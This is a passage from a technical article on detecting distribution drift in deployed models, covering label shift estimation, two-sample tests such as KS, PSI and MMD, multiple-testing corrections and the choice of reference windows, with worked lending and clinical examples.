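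$$0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.24 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{0.24-0.1}{0.8-0.1} = 0.20$$

The share of patients with pneumonia has doubled to 20%. The model's accuracy follows too, and has barely moved, from 89% to 88%.

Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of outcomes and call it Black Box Shift Estimation. A confusion matrix, $C$, holds the rate at which the model gives each prediction for each true outcome. The shares of predictions in the production window are $\mu_{\hat y} = C\mu_y$, where $\mu_y$ holds the unknown shares of outcomes, and inverting $C$ gives $\mu_y$. Every outcome that occurs in production must also occur in the reference data, and $C$ must be invertible, which with two outcomes means that the recall and the false positive rate must differ. Under these conditions, the shares of outcomes have changed if and only if the shares of predictions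 have changed.

The model need not be accurate or calibrated, but a weak model makes the estimate noisy. In a sample of 1,000 patients, a flagged share of 24% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Dividing by 0.7, the gap between recall and the false positive rate, gives a standard error of about 1.9 points for the base rate. If recall were 0.3 and the false positive rate 0.2, the gap would be 0.1, and dividing by it would multiply the sampling error by ten. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with a maximum-likelihood alternative that uses the model's probabilities in place of the true ones.

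For simplicity, suppose the model distinguishes only two kinds of X-ray, suspicious and clear, so the flagged share is all we can learn from unlabelled data. The rise in that share from 17% to 24% doesn't show that label shift is the right assumption, because at least two other explanations fit it equally well.

The first is covariate shift. Local doctors might start referring more patients with suspicious X-rays, while the chance of pneumonia stays at 47% for patients with suspicious X-rays and 2.4% for those with clear ones. The base rate is then only 13%.

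The other is concept drift. Another illness that causes similar shadows on the lungs might be spreading while pneumonia stays at 10%. The model would then flag the same share of pneumonia patients as before but more of everyone else, so a flagged patient would be less likely to have pneumonia.

| What happened | Flagged | Patients with pneumonia | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 17% | 10% | 89% | 47% |
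| Label shift: a pneumonia outbreak | 24% | 20% | 88% | 67% |
| Covariate shift: more suspicious referrals | 24% | 13% | 85% | 47% |
| Concept drift: a similar illness | 24% | 10% | 82% | 33% |

A clinic that assumed label shift would be right in the first case, but it would overestimate the number of pneumonia patients by 50% in the second and by 100% in the third.

Garg and colleagues construct a similar example from two bell curves and state that covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong, because of a sign error in their proof. The error rates of always predicting one class and always predicting the other sum to one. If covariate shift implies a higher error rate than label shift for one of these rules, it implies a lower one for the other, so both kinds of shift imply the same error rate for some classifier in between.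 The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the implied error rates differ.

To partly check the label shift assumption, the clinic can divide patients into several bands by predicted probability and compare the share in each band with the reference data. Under label shift, a single base rate must fit the shares in all the bands, so if no base rate fits them all, the assumption is false. A good fit doesn't prove the assumption, because covariate shift can produce the same shares.

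The choice between the two assumptions therefore has to rest on knowledge of how the data arise. Label shift is plausible when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms in Lipton and colleagues' example, and covariate shift is plausible when the inputs cause the outcome. Lending seems closer to covariate shift, since heavy debts can cause a default, but the layoffs in the lending example fit neither assumption.

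### Experiments with injected drift

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on the IEEE-CIS dataset of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and altered the next five 30-day windows in three ways. A single score combined monitors of the inputs, the predictions and the model's uncertainty with the age and completeness of the available labels. An alteration counted as detected if the score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same window unaltered.

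| Alteration | Windows in which the score detected it |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to three inputs, and 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| A growing share of frauds relabelled as legitimate, with inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

The zero follows from the design, because relabelling the frauds changed nothing that the monitors used. Their readings matched those for the unaltered data exactly, even though the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to 0.008 in the last window, compared with 0.142 without the relabelling. Any other relabelling would also have gone undetected. The run is a useful check that no labels had leaked into the monitors, but it has the same limit as the mental-health simulation.

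The other two alterations, which were detected perfectly, would also be harder to detect in deployment, where a monitor has no unaltered copy of the same month to compare with. Even without alteration, the composite score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five windows, largely because the labels were getting older and less complete.

Solozobov's companion study of 1.37 million loans, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, added identical noise to borrowers' incomes and debts in two scenarios, and in one of them also flipped up to 20% of the labels. Every label-free reading was the same in both scenarios. This too was certain in advance, but it matters for anyone who relies on inputs moving along with $P(Y\mid X)$. When both change, the alarm responds to the change in the inputs, and its size doesn't indicate how much the model has been damaged.

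### What each assumption allows

| Shift and assumption | What unlabelled data can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Any shift, with no assumption | Whether the inputs or the model's outputs have changed | The accuracy, the base rate and whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed |
| Covariate shift, with every kind of production case also present in the reference data | The accuracy and the base rate, by reweighting the reference cases | Whether $P(Y\mid X)$ really stayed the same |
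| Label shift, with an invertible confusion matrix | The new base rate and the accuracy | Whether $P(X\mid Y)$ really stayed the same, although the data can sometimes rule this out |
| Either covariate shift or label shift | Two candidate values for the accuracy | Which value is right |
| Concept drift with unchanged inputs | Nothing about the drift | Whether it happened and how much harm it did |
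| Concept drift with changed inputs | That the inputs have changed | Whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed as well, and by how much |
| Concept drift of limited size, with every kind of production case also present in the reference data | A range for the accuracy | Where in the range the accuracy lies, and whether the limit holds |

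## How are two windows of inputs compared?

A monitor without labels can still test whether the inputs have changed. In their survey of unsupervised drift detection, Hinder and colleagues break such a test into four stages:

1. Select two sets of cases, usually a reference window and a recent one. (How long each window should be is a separate problem.)
2. Summarise each set, for example by counting the applicants in each income band.
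3. Compute a dissimilarity, which is a number for how far apart the two summaries are.
4. Decide whether the number is large enough for an alarm, usually by working out how often chance alone would produce one as large.

### Four measures for a single input

Suppose the lender compares 1,000 applicants from the reference period with 1,000 from last month. To keep the arithmetic simple, every applicant earns one of four incomes.

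| Income | Reference data | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $30,000 | 25% | 20% |
| $40,000 | 25% | 30% |
| $50,000 | 25% | 40% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{prod}}(x)\right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of applicants who earn $x$ or less. At $30,000 this share is 50% in the reference data and 30% last month, which is the largest gap, so $D$ is 0.20. If nothing had changed, $D$ would exceed 0.061 in about 5% of comparisons of this size. That critical value holds for any continuous input, whatever the shape of its distribution. (With only four possible incomes, the false alarm rate is below 5%.)

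Pearson's chi-square test compares each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that would be expected if both windows had the same mix:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

The sum runs over all four incomes in both windows. For example, 350 of the 2,000 applicants earn $20,000, so $E$ is 175 in each window, while the observed counts are 250 and 100. The total is 109, and chance alone would push it above 7.8 in only 5% of comparisons. The test ignores the order of the categories, so it also works for inputs such as whether someone applied at a branch, online or by phone. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that the KS test doesn't suit such inputs because it needs an order.

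The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions:

$$W = \int \left|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{prod}}(x)\right| dx$$

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which incomes would have to change to turn one window into the other. In the example, it is $10,000 × (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15), or $5,000. A distance in dollars is easy to understand, but it has no general alarm threshold, and a few extreme values can dominate it. If one of the 1,000 applicants typed an income of $10 million by mistake, the distance could rise by about $10,000, while the KS statistic would change by at most 0.001.

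Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). With $p_i$ and $q_i$ as the shares of the reference data and the production window in bin $i$,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

For the lender's four bins this gives

$$0.137 + 0.011 + 0.009 + 0.071 = 0.228$$

which is above the customary alarm line of 0.2. The result depends on the bins. If the lender merged the two lower incomes and the two higher ones, the shares would move from 50% and 50% to 30% and 70%, and the PSI would be 0.17, with no alarm.

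### Where the 0.2 line comes from

The thresholds for PSI began as a rule of thumb. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, 0.10 to 0.25 is a reason to investigate, and anything higher is a change that may require a new model. A common variant draws the line at 0.2, which *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) calls the "standard industry setting". The lender's 0.23 would raise an alarm under the variant but only prompt an investigation under Lewis's rule.

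Neither line guarantees an error rate. Yurdakul (2018) made this criticism in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, and later work with Naranjo showed how to calculate the error rate. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the result. When nothing has changed,

$$\text{PSI} \approx \left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

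where $n$ and $m$ are the sizes of the two windows, $B$ is the number of bins, and $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is a chi-square variable with $B-1$ degrees of freedom. The false alarm rate of the 0.2 line follows from this:

| Cases in each window | 4 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 35% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With ten bins, the 0.2 threshold gives a 5% test only when each window has about 170 cases. With 1,000 cases in each, the 5% threshold would be 0.034.

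The formula is approximate. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases per window and at least five expected cases in every bin. In their simulations with 200 cases per window, the nominal 5% test on PSI raised false alarms in up to 6.1% of comparisons. The false alarm rate was about 4.3% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each window with the average of the two. It also detected fewer real changes than PSI (27% against 32%), though part of PSI's advantage probably came from its looser threshold.

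Empty bins are also a problem because the logarithm makes PSI infinite. A common fix is to replace the zero with a tiny share such as 0.01%. But if a bin held 5% of the reference data and is empty this week, that bin alone adds 0.31 to the PSI, which is enough to trigger an alarm. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite when a bin is empty.

### Large windows and trivial changes

A statistical test has the opposite weakness to a fixed line. For windows of $n$ and $m$ cases, the 5% critical value of the KS statistic is approximately

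$$D_{0.05} = 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

The alarm threshold is 0.061 for two windows of 1,000 inputs and 0.006 for two windows of 100,000. With the larger windows, a shift of one percentage point in the cumulative distribution would set off an alarm, although few lenders would act on it.

Du Pisanie and colleagues illustrate this with a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% men, measured on 100,000 people. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. They treated the old 50% as exact, but allowing for sampling error in both windows raises the p-value only to about 2.5%, still low enough for an alarm. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

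A p-value doesn't measure the size of a change, because a slight change observed for a long time can give the same p-value as a severe change observed briefly (Heyden, Fouché and colleagues, 2023, *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams*).

Potgieter and colleagues propose testing against a tolerance instead. The user states the largest acceptable movement in any category, such as five percentage points, and the test raises an alarm only if the data show that the population has moved further than that. Its threshold adapts to the window size and the number of categories. They also simulated Lewis's 0.25 line with ten equal bins and an exactly known reference population:

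| Cases in the window | Alarms when nothing has changed | Alarms when the true PSI is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

They count the near absence of alarms at 500 cases as a failure. That seems harsh, because Lewis's rule doesn't require a new model at 0.1. The results for small windows are a stronger objection to the rule, since a lender with 50 applicants who followed it would rebuild a sound model about a quarter of the time.

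### Comparing all inputs together

Tests on one input at a time miss changes in how inputs relate to each other, such as large debts shifting to the self-employed. Hinder and colleagues found that the KS test did little better than chance on artificial data in which the correlations between inputs changed but each input's distribution did not.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases from 0 to 1. A usual choice is

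$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the cases and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The test then has four steps:

1. Put the inputs on comparable scales, so that income in dollars doesn't swamp age in years.
2. Compute the average similarity between pairs within the reference data, between pairs within the production window, and between pairs with one case from each.
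3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result estimates the squared MMD.
4. Pool all the cases, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the result. Repeat this many times to find out how large it gets by chance.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the first window, 0.62 within the second and 0.55 between the two. The squared MMD is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If eight of 1,000 random reshuffles of the inputs between the windows give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (8 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.9%.

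This permutation test needs no formula for the distribution of the data, but it requires interchangeable cases. Two photographs of the same patient's eyes, for example, are not interchangeable, so *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) shuffles whole eye examinations rather than single images for its retina data.

MMD is slow because it compares every pair of cases, and two windows of 1,000 cases contain about two million pairs. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) replaces the kernel with 500 random features. On synthetic data with 768 dimensions, this faster version reached the same decisions as exact MMD.

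With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, MMD detects any difference between two distributions. With limited data, it can miss a change in one input when many others stay the same. When Singh shifted only people's ages, by up to 20 years, in a dataset with 14 inputs, MMD with default settings almost never raised an alarm, while the KS test raised one on up to 90% of the days with drift. Hinder and colleagues also found that MMD became less sensitive as they added inputs that hadn't changed.

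### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The lender can also train a classifier to tell the two windows apart. It labels every reference case "old" and every recent case "new", trains the classifier on half of each, and tests it on the rest. If the two windows have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. With 1,000 test cases split evenly, a one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when accuracy exceeds about 52.6%.

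D3, a detector that Gözüaçık and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to a data stream. It keeps two adjacent sliding windows and trains a logistic regression to separate them. It computes the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random new case a higher "new" score than a random old one. A value of 0.5 means the windows look alike, and D3 raises an alarm when the AUC passes a preset threshold. The false alarm rate of a fixed AUC threshold depends on the window size, as it does for the 0.2 threshold for PSI. A similar test that Singh ran with a threshold of 0.6 raised false alarms on about three of 30 quiet days with 50 cases a day, but on almost none with 250 or more.

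The classifier can find only the differences it can learn. Logistic regression adds up the effects of separate inputs, so it would miss the large debts moving to the self-employed if each input's own distribution stayed the same. A decision tree could find that change. In Hinder and colleagues' experiments on two datasets where only correlations changed, D3 with logistic regression was close to random guessing. With random forests, which combine many trees, D3 beat most other methods on one dataset, but a nearest-neighbour classifier did much better on the other.

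Unlike a p-value from MMD, the classifier also identifies the cases that look most "new", which helps an analyst work out what has changed.

### Principal components, text and images

Inputs with thousands of dimensions usually need to be reduced to fewer dimensions before any test. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference data vary most and describes each case by its position along a few of them. The detector PCA-CD then measures the divergence between the two windows along each component and raises an alarm when the largest divergence is too high. Heyden and colleagues cite criticisms that this method captures only linear combinations of inputs and misses changes that appear only when several components are considered together. PCA can also discard the direction that changes if the reference data barely varied along it.

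Heyden and colleagues' detector, ABCD, trains a model to compress and reconstruct each case, then monitors the reconstruction error for changes. They report an F1 score up to 20% better on average than the best competitor's, and ABCD also indicates which inputs changed. Hinder and colleagues advise against using a model's loss to detect drift, since the distribution can change without affecting the loss. Their experiments covered outlier and density models, not compression models, so their results don't directly conflict with ABCD's. The objection still applies in principle, and Heyden and colleagues state that ABCD detects only changes that affect the average reconstruction error.

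For text and images, teams mostly use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar numbers. The lender could embed applicants' free-text descriptions of what they want a loan for, then compare this month's embeddings with the reference ones using MMD or a classifier. The result depends on what the network has learned to represent. Embeddings from a network trained to recognise topics might not reflect a change in writing style.

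Standard formulas for a test's false alarm rate can fail on embeddings. *ASK-NN* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour test to compare language-model embeddings of research abstracts written by humans and by GPT-4. The test became good at telling the two groups apart as the samples grew, but the false alarm rate of its original version could depart from the intended 5% on real text. The paper therefore adds a version that shuffles the human and GPT-4 labels, as in the permutation test for MMD.

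Some methods learn the embedding from the stream itself. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (Wan, Liang and Yoon, 2024) trains a network to place samples from the same short period close together, and samples from distant periods or with added noise far apart. The method raises an alarm when two consecutive periods are further apart than 95% of the pairs taken from within single periods. It adapts to complex data, but its training assumes that distant periods differ, which is what a monitor is supposed to determine.

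### Testing the model's outputs

The deployed model already reduces each case to one or a few numbers, so a team can compare its predictions in the two windows. This is black-box shift detection, which Lipton and colleagues introduced for label shift. A lender would apply the KS test to the predicted probabilities of default. A model that sorts images into ten classes gives ten probabilities, each of which needs its own KS test. Alternatively, a chi-square test can compare how often the model predicts each class.

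Output tests focus on input changes that affect the model's predictions. If applicants' first names become longer but the model doesn't use names, its predictions stay the same and the test raises no alarm. But changes can also cancel out. One group of applicants can become riskier and another safer while the overall distribution of predictions hardly moves. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that lenders who watch only the average predicted default rate can miss such shifts.

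*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a KS test to the scores of content-safety classifiers and MMD to their internal embeddings. MMD can detect content moving to a new region of the embedding space even when the distribution of scores stays the same.

### False alarms from testing many features

If the lender tests 100 independent features at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quiet window is

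$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

Testing 100 features separately at the 5% significance level produces an average of five false alarms per comparison when no feature has drifted. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. Correlation between features lowers that chance, because their false alarms tend to occur together, but the average stays at five.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 100 features and a permitted rate of 5%, a feature raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/100, or 0.0005. The chance of any false alarm in a window is then at most 5%, however the features are related. Repeated checks need the same correction, because 52 independent weekly comparisons at 5% give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift.

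The cost is lower sensitivity. For two windows of 1,000 cases, the gap that the KS statistic must exceed rises by half when the lender corrects for 100 features:

| What the 5% limit covers | p-value needed | KS gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, one window | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| 100 features, one window | 0.0005 | 0.091 |
| 100 features, 52 weekly windows | 0.00001 | 0.111 |

The lender would need about 2,250 cases in each window to bring the 0.091 back down to 0.061. Permutation tests also become slower, because 100 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.01, and reaching 0.0005 takes at least 1,999.

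Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of tests, the next with $\alpha/(K-1)$, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. It can flag more features than Bonferroni with the same guarantee. But its first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's, so it never raises an alarm in a window where Bonferroni would raise none.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $i\alpha/K$, and flags the features with the $i$ smallest p-values. Suppose ten of the lender's 100 features have p-values of 0.004 and the rest are much higher. Bonferroni flags none of them, because 0.004 is above 0.0005, but Benjamini-Hochberg flags all ten, because 0.004 is below 10 × 0.05/100, or 0.005. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore suits changes that affect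 many features slightly. When nothing has changed, every flag is false, so the procedure also keeps the chance of any alarm at or below 5%, provided that the features are independent or positively related in a certain way.

A single test on all the inputs together, or on a single output, needs no correction for testing many features, but it still needs one for repeated checks. Hinder and colleagues found that adding unchanging inputs affected the two kinds of test differently. With the per-feature KS test, scores on data without drift became more like scores on drifting data. With MMD and D3, scores on data without drift stayed the same, and scores on drifting data became harder to distinguish from them.

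### What comparisons of the methods show

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), was for years the standard comparison. They altered two small-image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), in ways such as adding noise, rotating images and removing examples of one class. They counted how often each method detected the shift at a 5% significance level, with a Bonferroni correction where a method ran several tests.

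| What they tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value separately (KS) | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components separately (KS) | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| The model's class probabilities (KS) | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The model's predicted classes (chi-square) | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Output of an untrained encoder (MMD) | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
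| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The model's own probabilities worked best overall, even for shifts that violated the label shift assumption. Rabanser and colleagues were also surprised that separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. The classifier performed poorly with up to 100 images, because it needs data for both training and testing.

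These percentages are averages over shifts that range from easy to nearly impossible to detect, so they don't predict the detection rate in any real deployment. For example, when the researchers only removed images from one class, the best method detected the shift 70% of the time with 10,000 images. But in some of those runs they removed just a tenth of the images in one of the ten classes, which changes the class mix by about one percentage point. Output tests may also have less of an advantage for a lender, whose model returns one probability instead of ten.

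Newer comparisons don't establish that a different test is better. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to others. One model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They compared embeddings in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. For that model, the Cramér-von Mises test detected most shifted windows even with 16 images. This test is similar to KS but adds up squared gaps between the cumulative distributions. A test based on the Hellinger distance between histograms needed larger windows, and the results varied with the model and the collection. However, they counted alarms only on windows that had shifted, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

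They also tried detectors that check one image at a time. To catch 95% of the shifted images, those detectors would have flagged at least 83% of the normal ones. Pooling even a few dozen cases can therefore reveal a change that is hard to see in any single case.

Singh measured false alarms directly by simulating 30 quiet days on census data with 14 inputs. These are the average numbers of days with an alarm:

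| Cases per day | PSI above 0.2 | Old-or-new classifier | KS | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The chi-square formula also predicts a fall in PSI's false alarms, but for 14 inputs with ten evenly filled bins it predicts them on only about seven days at 100 cases, far fewer than the 29 reported. Nearly empty bins would explain the excess. The KS results are harder to believe. Without a correction, 14 independent tests at 5% would raise a false alarm on about 15 of 30 days, and a single test would do so on 1.5. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts for KS, MMD and a third test are identical with and without it. The corrected threshold is given as 0.007 but should be 0.0036 for 14 features. The study is therefore useful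 evidence about PSI in small windows, but not about the benefits or drawbacks of corrections.

Drift detectors are hard to compare, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), because nobody knows when drift occurred in most real data and synthetic drift is often unrealistic. As a compromise, the paper injects known changes into seven real data streams. A team can do much the same with its own reference data by drawing pairs of windows from a stable period to measure its monitor's false alarm rate. It can then alter one window in each pair, for example by moving 5% of applicants into a higher income band, to find out how large a change the monitor detects.

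## How should the windows be chosen, and do their alarms track lost accuracy?

Every comparison of inputs requires choosing two sets of cases, and that choice can matter more than the test. A lender that compares this month's applicants with last month's may detect no drift for years, while one that compares them with applicants from five years ago may get an alarm every month.

### Which past to compare with

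*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes the first four kinds of reference window below. The fifth suits data with a regular cycle.

| Reference | What the monitor compares recent cases with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Cases from one early period | Alarms continue after any lasting change, even a harmless one |
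| Sliding | The cases just before the recent window | Slow drift moves the reference too |
| Reservoir | An early set in which newer cases replace older ones at random | Slow drift still enters the reference, only later |
| Adaptive | The older part of a growing window, split by a test such as ADWIN | After an alarm, the changed data become the new normal |
| Seasonally matched | The same month or weekday in an earlier cycle | It needs at least one full cycle of history |

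Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a month, and the self-employed share rises from 20% by one percentage point every month. If each month is compared with the month before (a sliding reference), the expected difference is always one point, but a test at the 5% level raises an alarm only when the observed difference is about 4 points or more. That happens in 7% to 9% of months, hardly more than the 5% expected if nothing were changing. After 30 months, half the applicants are self-employed, and the lender has seen two or three alarms that look like false ones. If each month were compared with the first month instead (a fixed reference), the test would probably raise an alarm by the fourth month.

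Lukats and colleagues saw something similar on real data. SPLL, a detector with a sliding reference, sometimes raised no alarms. This almost always happened with large windows on a stream of insect recordings that changes gradually.

A fixed reference, by contrast, can keep raising alarms after a harmless change. When the advertising campaign raises the share of self-employed applicants to half, the model's probabilities stay correct, but the monitor raises an alarm every month from then on. A sliding reference produces one alarm and then none, because the new applicants have become the reference. But its alarms would also stop after a harmful change, even if nobody had repaired the model. A sensible compromise is to keep the reference fixed until matured loans show that the model still works on the new population, and then replace it with those loans.

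ADWIN can find slow drift that a sliding reference misses, because its window keeps growing until two parts of it differ. In the lender's case, the self-employed share is three points higher in the second half of the first six months than in the first half, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. ADWIN requires stronger evidence than that because it tries many splits, but after eight months the gap is 4.2 standard errors. It then drops the older data and starts again from a population that has already shifted, so it reports a series of small changes but never the total change.

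A seasonal reference removes alarms that recur every year. If more people borrow for holidays each December, the lender can compare this December with last December. But the comparison also reflects a full year of other changes, and a one-month reference has only a twelfth of the year's cases.

### Window length and overlap

A longer window is less noisy but reacts more slowly, because it dilutes a recent change with older cases. Suppose the inputs change suddenly and the lender has a large fixed reference. Two weeks later, an eight-week window still contains six weeks of old cases, so it shows only a quarter of the change. Its larger sample halves the noise compared with a two-week window, so its evidence, measured in standard errors, is half as strong. Eight weeks after the change, its evidence is twice as strong as the two-week window's. The best length is therefore the time since the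 change, which the lender doesn't know. The lender could run several lengths together, but would then have to correct for more tests.

None of the publications that Lukats and colleagues reviewed explained how to choose a window size that represents a stable period. In their own tests on a synthetic stream with a 500-case cycle, the settings that performed badly or raised alarms at regular intervals often had windows of 100 or 250 cases. When the window is shorter than the cycle, the detector flags the cycle itself as drift.

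The number of cases needed also depends on which data the monitor tests. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) replaced a growing share of the chest X-rays in a window with images of men. With 4,000 images in each window, their monitor detected the change once 40% had been replaced. With 500 images, it did not detect the change even at 50%. If about half the patients were men initially, replacing 40% raises the share of men to 70%, which a count of patients' recorded sex would detect easily with 500 patients. Hospitals that hold such records can test them directly, in addition to testing the images.

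If the reference and production windows share cases, they look more alike than they are. Kore and colleagues therefore left 30 days between their two windows when they followed X-rays over time, which also made it less likely that a patient appeared in both. Successive production windows can overlap too. A lender that tests the last four weeks every week reuses three-quarters of the cases each time, so one unusual week can cause four alarms in a row that are not separate pieces of evidence.

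### A mean that rises from 0 to 10

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that the drift a detector finds depends partly on how the data is divided into windows. In its example, a measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises steadily from 0 to 10. A detector should compare the start with the end, but it has only a window of past values and has to split that window somewhere.

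If it splits the window in half, the earlier half has a mean of 2.5 and the later half a mean of 7.5. The gap is 5, although the true distance between start and end is 10. Other splits change the picture in a different way:

| Where the window is split | Earlier part: mean and standard deviation | Later part: mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| After the first tenth | 0.5 and 1.0 | 5.5 and 2.8 |
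| In the middle | 2.5 and 1.8 | 7.5 and 1.8 |
| Before the last tenth | 4.5 and 2.8 | 9.5 and 1.0 |
| True start and end | 0 and 1 | 10 and 1 |

For a steady rise, the means differ by 5 wherever the split falls, but the split changes the spread of each part and how much the two overlap. An early split describes the start well and the end badly, and a late split does the reverse.

The lender can avoid some of this by comparing only the first tenth of the data with the last tenth. The means are then 0.5 and 9.5, close to the truth, though the comparison uses only a fifth of the data. This works because the lender knows which past period matters to it, the one when it knew how well the model performed. The dilemma is harder for a detector that has to find when one stable period ended and another began.

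### Eleven streams, with and without detectors

Gower-Winter and colleagues then tested whether drift detectors help a model that keeps learning. They used 11 real or partly real data streams, including electricity prices, weather, keystrokes and insect recordings, each with between 1,600 and 581,012 cases. Each model predicted a case, received the true label immediately and learned from it.

They paired four detectors with two simple classifiers: naive Bayes, which treats inputs as independent within each class, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. DDM and ADWIN are supervised detectors and monitored the classifier's errors. D3 and IBDD monitored only the inputs. D3 uses a second classifier to tell old cases from new, and they ran one version with logistic regression and another with a Hoeffding tree. IBDD measures the average squared difference between two windows.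 Each alarm reset the classifier to its untrained state. For comparison, other copies were reset at fixed intervals, mostly every 60 cases, or not at all.

| What triggers a restart | Median rank with naive Bayes | Median rank with a Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 13 |
| A timer | 12 | 13 |
| DDM | 14 | 9 |
| ADWIN | 16 | 12 |
| D3 with logistic regression | 15 | 10 |
| D3 with a Hoeffding tree | 9 | 9 |
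| IBDD | 10 | 11 |

The ranks are out of 22 methods, and a lower rank means higher accuracy. Random forests took the top places. An adaptive forest with built-in drift detectors had a median rank of 2. A Mondrian forest, which learns continuously without a detector, had a median rank of 3, as did an ordinary random forest retrained at intervals on all past data. An ordinary forest retrained only on the latest batch ranked 4th, and a forest trained once on the first 100 cases ranked 14th. A Hoeffding tree that replaces its own failing branches ranked 11th, always predicting the most common class ranked 21st, and repeating the last label ranked 22nd.

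The ordinary forests did this well even though they learned only once every 50 to 5,000 cases, while the continuous learners updated after each case. When Gower-Winter and colleagues put the adaptive and Mondrian forests on the same slower schedule, one of the two ordinary forests was the most accurate of the four on every stream. They question the purpose of a detector if keeping the data and retraining works better.

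### Does higher accuracy prove that a detector found drift?

In most real streams nobody knows when drift occurred, so researchers often judge a detector by whether acting on its alarms makes the model more accurate. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if detecting drift improves accuracy, better accuracy doesn't show that the detector found drift, because something else may have caused the gain. Frequent retraining on recent data could raise accuracy by itself, since neighbouring cases in many streams resemble each other.

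Their own results allow a test, because the timer retrains without detecting anything. These are the accuracies of naive Bayes on two of the streams:

| What triggers a restart | Electricity prices | Insects, with sudden changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.3% | 53.6% |
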